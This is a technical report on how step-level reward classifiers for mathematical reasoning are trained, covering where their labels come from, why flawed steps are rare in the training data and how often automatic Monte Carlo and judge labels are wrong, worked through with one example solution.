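# Class imbalance and noisy labels in training step-level reward classifiers

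## What is a step-level reward classifier, and where do its labels come from?

Language models usually solve math problems by writing a chain of reasoning steps that ends in an answer. A reward model is a second model that scores this output, and developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or to train the first model further. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. The basic form of PRM is a classifier that outputs the probability that each step is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this form discriminative, as opposed to generative PRMs, which write an assessment in words. "Step classifier" is a shorter name for a discriminative PRM.

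Step scores show where a solution goes wrong, which a single score for the whole solution cannot do. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) also argue that rewarding steps is safer, because it favours reasoning that people endorse over any reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The difficulty is in the training data, which consists of solutions with labelled steps. In most such datasets, correct steps far outnumber flawed ones, and the cheapest labels are often wrong.

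### A worked solution

Maya buys twelve pens at 3 dollars each, gets a quarter off the total, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? The right answer is 23 dollars. Suppose a language model writes this:

1. Twelve pens at 3 dollars each cost 36 dollars.
2. The discount is a quarter of 36 dollars, which is 9 dollars.
3. After the discount the pens cost 36 − 9 = 25 dollars.
4. Maya pays with 50 dollars, so her change is 50 − 25 dollars.
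5. 50 − 25 = 25.
6. The answer is 25 dollars.

Step 3 is flawed because 36 − 9 is 27. A step is flawed if it is incorrect given the problem and the steps before it, whatever the final answer. Steps 4 to 6 are harder to classify because they follow from step 3 and contain no new error, but they carry a wrong price towards a wrong answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the correctness of steps after the first error as ambiguous for this reason.

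Researchers handle the ambiguity in different ways. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, delete every step after the first one labelled incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats all the later steps as incorrect when it derives step labels for an evaluation. The choice changes the class balance considerably. Maya's solution has two correct steps and one flawed step if the later steps are deleted, but four flawed steps if they are kept and labelled incorrect.

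### The classifier and its loss

Write $x$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ for the steps. The classifier takes in the problem and the solution up to step $t$, and outputs

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a language model with weights $\theta$ that outputs a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps that number to the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues built theirs by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that output one value. Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary language model and trained it to predict one extra token, the label, after each step. Both models learn only from labels at the ends of steps. The usual implementation, shown in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), masks all other tokens so that they add nothing to the loss.

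With $y_t = 1$ for a step labelled correct and $y_t = 0$ for a step labelled flawed, the standard loss is the cross-entropy summed over steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t) \log (1 - r_t) \,\big].$$

Suppose the classifier scores Maya's step 3 at 0.9. If the label is 0, the step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.30, to the loss, and training pushes the score down strongly. If the label is wrongly 1, the step adds only about 0.11, and training pushes the score up slightly. Every labelled step has the same weight in the sum, whichever class it belongs to.

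*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines supervised training as maximising the probability of the true position of the first error, which leads to the same loss. If the step scores are probabilities, the probability that the first error falls at step $j$ is $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{j-1}(1 - r_j)$. The negative logarithm of that product is the cross-entropy above, cut off after step $j$. For Maya's solution it is $-\log r_1 - \log r_2 - \log(1 - r_3)$. Deleting the later steps therefore amounts to training a model to locate first errors, and each flawed solution then supplies exactly one flawed step, however long the solution is.

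### Human labels

The best-known human-labelled collection is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is technically valid but either makes no progress or is subtly misleading. The labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one path. Prospective labellers first labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

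For about 95% of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept labelling costs low and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because a correct solution then yields the same information under both methods. The training set holds about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best classifier scored highly, so the sample is far from random. They retrained the classifier between rounds of collection. Later users generally need two classes rather than three. Zheng and colleagues, for example, count neutral steps as correct.

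On Maya's solution a careful labeller marks steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative, and stops.

### Monte Carlo labels

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and most training data since PRM800K has been labelled automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step by testing whether a model can still reach the right answer from it, which a computer can check without judging whether the step itself is correct. The procedure needs a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a language model called the completer.

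1. Cut the solution off after step $t$.
2. Have the completer continue it to the end $K$ times, with some randomness, giving final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$.
3. Compare each answer with $a^*$.
4. Turn the number of successes into a label, and repeat for the other steps.

The last stage has two common versions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes them as

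$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels, largely for convenience, and obtained around 440,000 labelled solutions without human annotators. A soft label fits into the cross-entropy formula unchanged, and the loss is then smallest when the score equals the label. Zhang and colleagues used squared error for soft labels instead.

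Suppose that two of eight continuations from Maya's step 3 redo the subtraction, get 27, and end at 23 dollars. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks a flawed step as correct. If each continuation independently recovers with probability 0.25, at least one of eight will recover about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The soft label is closer to the 0 that a flawed step should get, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.15 at eight continuations. When a problem is too hard for the completer, every continuation fails and even a correct step gets a 0.

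The "any success" rule is a convention, and other cut-offs are possible. Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that performance fell as the cut-off rose, so they kept the lenient rule. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies step classifiers to software testing, uses a stricter rule. It normally compares a step's success rate with that of the preceding prefix, but uses a cut-off of 0.5 for first steps and for steps after a prefix with no successes. Under this rule, if seven of eight continuations from step 2 reached the right answer but only two of eight from step 3 did, step 3 would probably be labelled flawed.

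Running eight continuations from every step takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute with binary search. The method runs continuations from the midpoint of a solution, then repeats this in the second half if any continuation succeeds and in the first half if none does. The number of steps tested therefore grows with the logarithm of the solution's length. But the search has the same weakness as the hard label. On Maya's solution, it tests step 3, finds two successes and moves to the second half. If no continuation from step 4 or later succeeds, it places the first error at step 4.

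Zhang and colleagues see a conceptual problem with Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. That chance depends partly on the completer, but whether the step is correct does not. Training on these labels therefore produces something close to what reinforcement learning researchers call a value model, which predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

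### Judge labels

The other automatic method is to have a language model judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, the problem and the solution divided into numbered paragraphs. They prompted it to analyze each paragraph in turn, recalculating where useful, and to stop at the first error. Paragraphs before the error are labeled correct, and the one that contains it is labeled flawed. The prompt includes no reference answer, so the method also works on problems whose answers nobody can check automatically. But the judge may not be competent enough to spot every error. If it misses the slip in step 3, it will label that step correct, as hard Monte Carlo labeling does for an unrelated reason.

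Judge labels have since spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. For proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) uses a stricter method. It pairs each step with a line in Lean 4, a formal language whose software checks proofs mechanically, and labels the step by whether the line passes. A false equation such as 36 − 9 = 25 has no valid formal proof, so it fails the check. But a sound step can also fail if its Lean line refers to a library theorem in a form the software does not accept.

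Here are the labels for Maya's solution, with invented but plausible success counts and a judge that catches the slip.

| Step | Human | Continuations that reach 23 | Soft label | Hard label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 2 | positive | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 3 | negative | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | flawed |
| 4 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |
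| 5 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

### From step scores to a choice between solutions

The most common use of a step classifier is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. This requires reducing the step scores to one number per solution. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, reasoning that a solution is as good as its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues take the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier steps are. Another option is to use only the last step's score.

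These rules can disagree. Suppose a classifier scores the six steps of Maya's flawed solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.96, and scores each of the six steps of a correct solution 0.85. The minimum ranks the correct solution higher, 0.85 to 0.60. The product ranks the flawed one higher, 0.47 to 0.38, because six slightly low scores reduce the product more than one much lower score does. The last step's score also ranks the flawed one higher, 0.96 to 0.85. In practice the gap may be small. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. They note that the product slightly penalises long solutions.

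The source of the labels also affects which way of combining step scores works best. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked best for several classifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judge labels. Their explanation is that Monte Carlo scores at successive steps are overlapping forecasts of the same final outcome, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times.

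Researchers also use best-of-N to test the classifier, reporting how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. The usual baseline is majority voting among the N answers. Because the test scores only final answers, it doesn't penalize a classifier for accepting flawed steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer.

### Measures of a step classifier

The simplest direct measures are the share of correct steps that the classifier accepts and the share of flawed steps that it rejects. When most steps are correct, overall accuracy mainly reflects the first share and can hide the second. In this literature, a "false positive" is usually a flawed step that the classifier accepts, but Lightman and colleagues also use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. In this report, "false acceptance" means accepting a flawed step, and "false rejection" means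 rejecting a correct one.

Two benchmarks recur. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors, which gave 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so some test labels are themselves doubtful. The cases fall into nine categories under three headings:

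- **Simplicity:** redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- **Soundness:** false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions and deceptively altered statements, plus a control category of alternative solutions that are entirely correct.

The simplicity heading stretches the notion of a flawed step, since a redundant step can be perfectly true.

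PRMBench summarizes a model's performance with the PRMScore, $w_1 F1_{\text{neg}} + w_2 F1$. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class in question) and recall (the share of that class that the model flags). $F1$ measures how well the model finds correct steps, and $F1_{\text{neg}}$ measures how well it finds flawed ones. Song and colleagues chose the weights to spread out the tested models' scores. A PRMBench case has 13.4 steps on average, 2.1 of them erroneous, so a classifier that accepted every step would get an $F1$ of roughly 0.91 and an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of zero.

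ProcessBench labels only the first error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions that language models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Its problems come from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues kept it only if three of at most five annotators agreed. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, and misunderstood concepts, as well as missing justifications if they affect the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks justification, even if the step is true, so its classifier may flag solutions too early by ProcessBench's standard. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its shortfall on the benchmark, but does not test the idea.

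When researchers test a step classifier on ProcessBench, they take the first step that scores below a threshold as the predicted error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. For classifiers that output scores rather than verdicts, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on GSM8K, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. With the scores above, a classifier using a threshold of 0.5 would find no error in Maya's solution, but at 0.7 it would identify the exact step where she went wrong.

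The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F1 = \frac{2\, A_{\text{err}}\, A_{\text{ok}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{ok}}},$$

where $A_{\text{err}}$ is the share of solutions with an error in which the classifier finds the exact first flawed step, and $A_{\text{ok}}$ is the share of error-free solutions that it passes without a flag. Despite the name, this F1 involves no precision or recall. Accepting everything gives $A_{\text{ok}} = 100\%$, $A_{\text{err}} = 0$ and an F1 of zero; accuracies of 95% and 20% give 33%, well below their ordinary average of 57.5%. The measure is also harsh on occasional false rejections. A classifier that accepts each correct step with probability 0.95, independently, passes only about 66% of error-free solutions with eight steps.

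## How rare are flawed steps in the training data, and why?

Flawed steps make up about 4% to 21% of the labelled steps in the training sets below. All of these sets except PRM800K include problems with images. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a recount of PRM800K and counts for two sets of its own: MC-300K, which has ordinary Monte Carlo labels, and Athena-5K, which keeps only steps that a weak and a strong completer label alike. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualPRM400K, which has Monte Carlo labels, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a count for its later version, v1.1. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced VL-PRM300K, labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge.

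| Dataset | Labels | Correct steps | Flawed steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, count by Lightman and colleagues | human | 73.1% | no separate figure | 14.2% end correctly |
| PRM800K, count in *Athena* | human | 76%, plus 12% neutral | 12% | no figure |
| MC-300K | Monte Carlo | 81% | 19% | no figure |
| Athena-5K | Monte Carlo, two completers | 79% | 21% | no figure |
| VL-PRM300K | judge | 83% | 17% | 23% fully correct |
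| VisualPRM400K | Monte Carlo | about 90% | about 10% | no figure |
| VisualPRM400K-v1.1 | Monte Carlo | 96.43% | 3.57% | 7.67% contain both kinds of step |

### The two counts of PRM800K

The counts of PRM800K appear to differ mainly in how they treat neutral steps. In the *Athena* count, 76% of steps are positive and 88% are either positive or neutral. The older figure of 73.1% is much closer to 76%, so it probably counts only positive steps as correct. The size of the dataset is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or 10.7 per solution. If the other 26.9% of labels were all negative, each solution would have nearly three negative steps on average, yet for most of the data labellers stopped at the first negative step and rated alternatives only at that point.

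Filtering might explain the remaining gap of three percentage points, since the researchers discarded quality-control labels and unfinished tasks before training, but *Athena* gives no counting rule. The treatment of neutral steps matters more. The ratio of correct to flawed steps is about 7 to 1 if neutral steps count as correct and about 3 to 1 if they count as flawed.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, interpret the 14.2% of solutions that "end in correct solution" as the share that are fully correct. That fits the main phase of collection, where labelling stopped at the first negative step and the share was 13.2%, but not the small first phase. In that phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly but only 58.6% of steps were correct, because labellers rated several alternatives for each step and the solution then continued from a good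 one.

### Correct steps before the first error

A wrong solution usually has several correct steps before its first error, so flawed steps can be rare even where flawed solutions are common. Agrawal and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap between 73.1% and 14.2%. Their other reason, that correct question-and-answer pairs are easier to collect from open sources, doesn't fit PRM800K because its makers sampled the solutions from their own model and mostly chose wrong ones.

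A simple model shows how the two shares are related. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps, each step has the same probability $e$ of being flawed if all earlier steps are correct, and labelling stops at the first error. The whole solution is correct with probability $(1-e)^T$. Each flawed solution supplies exactly one flawed step, so the expected number of flawed steps per solution is $1-(1-e)^T$. A labeller reaches step $t$ only if the previous $t-1$ steps are correct, so the expected number of labelled steps is

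$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-e)^{t-1} = \frac{1-(1-e)^T}{e}.$$

The expected number of flawed steps divided by the expected number of labelled steps is $e$ for solutions of any length, even though longer solutions are less likely to be fully correct. The last column of the table below uses a different rule, which also counts every step after the first error as flawed.

| Chance of error per step | Steps | Fully correct solutions | Flawed steps, labels stop at first error | Flawed steps, later steps count as flawed |
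|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 77% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 10 | 60% | 5% | 24% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 10% | 41% |
| 10% | 20 | 12% | 10% | 60% |

Errors cluster on hard problems, which makes flawed steps rarer still. Suppose each solution has ten steps, and half the problems have no chance of error while the other half have a 10% chance per step. The average chance of error is 5% per step, but only 3.9% of labelled steps are flawed, because labelling stops at the first flawed step and so hard problems contribute fewer labelled steps than easy ones.

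If labelling stops at the first error, the share of flawed steps equals the share of flawed solutions divided by the average number of labelled steps per solution, whatever the chance of error. In VL-PRM300K, 77% of solutions contain an error and the average length is 4.55 steps, which predicts 16.9% flawed steps, close to the reported 17%. For PRM800K the same division predicts about 8%, but *Athena* reports 12%. Labellers also rated rejected alternatives at the first error, which could account for some of the excess.

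The relation also limits how much choosing wrong solutions can reduce the class imbalance. Even if every solution in PRM800K were flawed, with one negative step each and the same number of labels, only about 9% of the labeled steps would be flawed.

### Steps after the first error

Lightman et al., Zhang et al. and Ong et al. all leave out most or all steps after the first error. For its baseline classifiers, *AutoPRM* (2024) instead has annotators find the first significant error and labels every later step "incorrect". In twenty-step solutions, this choice alone can raise the share of flawed steps from 5% to 39%, as the table shows.

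However, a classifier trained on the extra labels to reject steps 4 to 6 of Maya's solution learns to recognise solutions that have already gone wrong, which is a different skill from spotting the faulty subtraction in step 3.

VisualPRM400K keeps all steps and gives each its own Monte Carlo label, but flawed steps are still scarce. In v1.1, about 113,000 steps are flawed, or 3.57% of the total. About 43,000 solutions contain both correct and flawed steps, and these solutions have at most 2.6 flawed steps each on average. Cutting every solution at its first flawed step would probably reduce the flawed share to 2% or less.

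### Easy problems and capable generators

A model that can solve most of the problems it gets will write mostly correct steps. VisualPRM400K-v1.1 seems to consist largely of such steps. Li and colleagues report that continuations from its steps reach the right answer 86% of the time on average. Based on their counts, roughly nine in ten solutions have no step labeled flawed. In the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates within each source, 12.57% of the steps were flawed. That quarter held almost nine-tenths of the dataset's flawed steps.

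*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) lists 38 subsets of problems in v1.1, covering general questions about images, charts and documents as well as science and mathematics. About 10% of steps were flawed in the first version, compared with 3.57% in v1.1. Both versions used the same rule and 16 continuations per step, so the most likely reason for the drop is a change in the problems or the solutions, although neither *VisualPRM* nor Li and colleagues explain it.

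The share of flawed steps also depends on which model writes the solutions. *PSPO* (2024) describes a human-labelled set in which steps from GPT-3.5 were mostly positive, so its makers added steps from other models, including Abel-7b, to get more negative examples.

Filtering by difficulty can also change the mix of correct and flawed steps. *ReARTeR* (2025), which trains a step classifier for systems that retrieve documents while reasoning, discards questions on which continuations always succeed. These would supply only correct steps. It also discards questions on which continuations always fail, even with a stronger generator. These would supply long runs of zeros that don't show where the reasoning went wrong.

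### The rule for hard labels

Hard labels mark some flawed steps as correct, because a step needs only one successful continuation to count as correct. If the completer recovers from a flawed step with probability $q$, the step is labelled flawed with probability $(1-q)^K$, where $K$ is the number of continuations. With $q = 0.1$, that is 43% for eight continuations and 19% for sixteen. Suppose 15% of steps are truly flawed and all have this chance of recovery. Then 6.5% of steps would be labelled flawed with eight continuations and 2.8% with sixteen, ignoring correct steps that are labelled flawed because every continuation fails. Adding continuations therefore worsens the class imbalance in hard labels, even though it makes soft labels more precise.

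A higher cut-off would label more steps as flawed. *ReARTeR*, for example, counts a step as correct only if more than half of the continuations succeed. In *VisualPRM*, Wang and colleagues tried a cut-off above zero to reduce the number of flawed steps labelled as correct, but found that it made the classifier worse.

The any-success rule can explain at most part of the very low shares of flawed steps. MC-300K has ordinary Monte Carlo labels too, and 19% of its steps are flawed, more than five times the share in VisualPRM400K-v1.1. The difference more likely comes from the problems, the generators and the completers, though the published counts don't separate their effects.

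### How much of the imbalance is real?

Some of the imbalance would remain even with perfect labels, because capable models write mostly correct steps on manageable problems. Data collection also affects the share of flawed steps. Easy problems and strong generators lower it, choosing wrong solutions raises it, and cutting solutions at the first error removes steps that a different convention would count as flawed. Developers can reverse these choices by sampling or cutting solutions differently.

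When the labelling rule causes the imbalance, the missing flawed steps are still in the dataset but are labelled as correct. Giving more weight to the steps labelled as flawed won't fix those errors. Measuring how much the rule contributes to the 3.57% figure in VisualPRM400K-v1.1 would require human labels on a sample of the same steps. A comparison with another dataset can't isolate the rule's effect, because the problems and generators differ as well as the labels.

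### The share of flawed steps in use

The mix of steps given to a classifier in use depends on where the solutions come from, how hard the problems are, and which steps it has to score. Any of these can differ from the training data. Lightman and colleagues trained their classifier mostly on wrong solutions, then tested it by using it to choose among solutions sampled uniformly from the generator. Their training set therefore probably had a larger share of wrong solutions than the test samples, at least on problems that the generator usually solved.

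In VisualPRM400K, by contrast, flawed steps are rarer than in its companion test set, VisualProcessBench, for which people labelled every step of 2,866 solutions. Of the test set's 26,950 steps, 61.5% are correct, 9.9% neutral and 28.5% flawed, about eight times the flawed share in v1.1 of the training data. The two sets differ in material as well as labelling method. The test solutions average 9.4 steps, against 5.6 in the training data, and come from several models working on mathematical and academic problems. In PRMBench, where the errors are deliberate, about 16% of steps are flawed.

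How developers use the classifier also affects which steps it scores. In best-of-N selection, it scores complete solutions, including the steps after an error that many training sets leave out. In a guided search, it scores possible next steps and the search continues from the highest-scoring ones, so its mistakes affect which partial solutions it scores later. In reinforcement learning, the generator changes during training, and the share of flawed steps changes with it.

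Harder problems can raise the share of flawed steps, even in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and manually checked the reasoning in some that had the right answer. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems, and the difference was clearest between GSM8K and Omni-MATH.

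## How often are automatic labels wrong, and in which direction?

On ProcessBench, where human experts have marked the first error, Monte Carlo labels appear to misplace it in about half of the solutions. Four judge models from 2024 got between 15% and 42% of the solutions wrong. Errors in both directions are common, though they tend to occur on different problems. Some labels mark a flawed step as correct, which hides the kind of mistake the classifier should learn to catch, and others mark a correct step as flawed, which teaches it to reject sound reasoning.

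### The two errors of a hard Monte Carlo label

Let $r$ be the probability that one continuation from a step reaches the right answer, and let $K$ be the number of continuations. Under the any-success rule, as Li and colleagues write it,

$$P(\text{label} = \text{correct}) = 1 - (1-r)^K.$$

The formula depends on $r$ and $K$ but not on whether the step is correct. A flawed step is therefore mislabeled with probability $1-(1-r)^K$, and a correct step with probability $(1-r)^K$.

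Suppose $r = 0.1$. The step could be flawed, with the completer recovering one time in ten, or it could be correct, on a problem that the completer rarely solves. With eight continuations, the flawed step is labeled "correct" 57% of the time and the correct step is labeled "flawed" 43% of the time. With sixteen, these error rates are 81% and 19%.

| Chance of success $r$ | Flawed step labelled correct, K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 | Correct step labelled flawed, K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
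|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | over 99% | 43% | 19% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 99% | over 99% | 10% | 1% | under 1% |

Sampling more continuations per step (a larger $K$) means fewer correct steps are labeled incorrect, but more incorrect steps are labeled correct. As $K$ grows, the rule labels every step correct unless no continuation from it can reach the right answer, so extra compute alone can't make these labels accurate.

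A stricter rule mislabels more correct steps but fewer flawed ones. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* normally labels a step correct only if its success rate is at least 0.9 times that of the preceding prefix. With eight continuations from each, the step needs at least as many successes as the prefix. If a correct step leaves the chance of success at 50%, sampling variation alone will give it fewer successes than the prefix about 40% of the time, and the rule will label it flawed. The any-success rule would do so only 0.4% of the time. But if a flawed step cuts the chance from 50% to 10%, the stricter rule labels it correct only about 5% of the time, compared with 57% for the any-success rule. After labeling, the paper drops solutions on which a judge disagrees with any label, which may remove many of the errors the stricter rule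 adds.

The hard label discards some of the information in the number of successes. Li and colleagues call a step reliable if $r$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, and calculate the probability that a step with $k$ successes is unreliable. With a uniform prior on $r$ and $\tau = 0.25$, that probability is 95% for one success out of sixteen, 43% for four out of sixteen, and about 1% for eight out of sixteen.

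However, a step that is unreliable in this sense may still be correct, because correct steps on hard problems also have a low $r$. When Li and colleagues required at least two successes instead of one to label a step correct, the F1 of one of their classifiers on VisualProcessBench fell from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0. They attribute the drop to higher cut-offs mislabeling correct steps on hard problems. The result suggests that many steps with one or two successes are correct.

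### Where the labels place the first error

Small error rates per step add up over a solution. Suppose five correct steps precede the first error and each has $r = 0.3$. With eight continuations per step, each step has a 6% chance that all eight fail, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five steps is 26%. When it does, the labels place the first error too early. If $r$ is 0.6 instead, the chance is only about 0.3%.

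The labels place an error too late when the completer recovers from it, as it sometimes does from step 3 of Maya's solution.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied both kinds of misplacement, too early and too late, on all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B as completers. Each completer wrote eight continuations per step, and they compared the first step from which no continuation succeeded with the first error marked by human annotators. They set the first error of an error-free solution at infinity, so an error that the labels miss entirely counts as placed too late.

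They also measured how well each completer could solve each problem from scratch. For a problem $q$ with answer $a^*$, they define the completer's self-confidence as

$$SC(q) = P(\text{the completer's answer to } q \text{ is } a^*),$$

and estimate it from sixteen attempts. Despite the name, this is a success rate and has nothing to do with how sure the model claims to be.

Errors placed too early were concentrated on problems with low self-confidence. This fits the formula, since a completer that rarely solves a problem will often fail even from correct steps. Errors placed too late were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence for the more capable Qwen completer, which could repair the mistake on those problems, but were spread more evenly for Llama.

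Overall, labels were more accurate where self-confidence was high. Ding and colleagues examined solutions with self-confidence of at least 0.75 whose labels put the error in the wrong place. The labeled position was usually close to the true one and more often late than early. The completer can apparently repair the first mistake but fails once further mistakes have built on it.

Ding and colleagues also give an overall noise ratio for two of the completers, 56.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. They don't define the ratio, but it is probably the share of solutions in which the labelled and true positions differ. ProcessBench is a hard test for these labels because 3,000 of its 3,400 solutions are to competition problems. A training set of grade-school problems should have fewer wrong labels.

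### Single steps compared with human labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels with human labels step by step on a test subset of PRM800K, whereas a first-error test can count a whole solution as wrong even if most of its step labels are right. Before any correction, the labels from seven completers have accuracies from 0.610 to 0.665 and F1 scores from 0.521 to 0.698.

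The paper's first correction discounts continuations that succeed by repairing the step, so it can only change labels from correct to flawed. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct spotting these repairs, the correction raises the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's labels from 0.610 to 0.710 and their F1 from 0.521 to 0.709. This F1 most likely refers to flawed steps, because with label changes in only that direction, the F1 for correct steps could not exceed about 0.59 at an accuracy of 0.710.

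On this reading, the two scores also show the direction of the errors. With accuracy $A$, the share of all steps that are flawed and carry the label "flawed" is

$$\frac{F1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F1)}.$$

The rest of the accuracy comes from correct steps labelled correct. The last two columns of the table show this calculation for the published scores.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Flawed and labelled flawed | Correct and labelled correct |
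|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |

If all seven completers labelled the same steps, at least 40% of those steps are flawed and at least 41% are correct, so the subset is much more balanced than the PRM800K training data. Labelling every step as correct would give an accuracy of at most 60%, so the Monte Carlo labels are only slightly more accurate than that.

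The completers also err in opposite directions. Within the limits just given, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B labels between 37% and 57% of the correct steps as flawed, and at most 33% of the flawed steps as correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labels between 47% and 64% of the flawed steps as correct, and at most 34% of the correct steps as flawed. The two larger general-purpose models resemble Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other math models lie in between. This may be because general-purpose models are more likely to revise the steps they are given. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to which error is more common.

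### Right answers reached through flawed steps

Some solutions contain flawed steps but still reach the right answer. Suppose Maya's solution had said in step 5 that 50 − 25 = 23. This second slip would cancel the first, and the solution would end at the correct answer, 23 dollars. A completer continuing from step 5 would probably just restate that answer, so the Monte Carlo labels would mark step 5 as correct.

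In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each source of problems. Annotators found errors in many of the solutions with right answers.

| Source | Solutions with the right answer | With a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise when they manually checked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The figures are high partly because ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Continuations are unlikely to reveal a missing justification, because the later steps may be the same with or without it.

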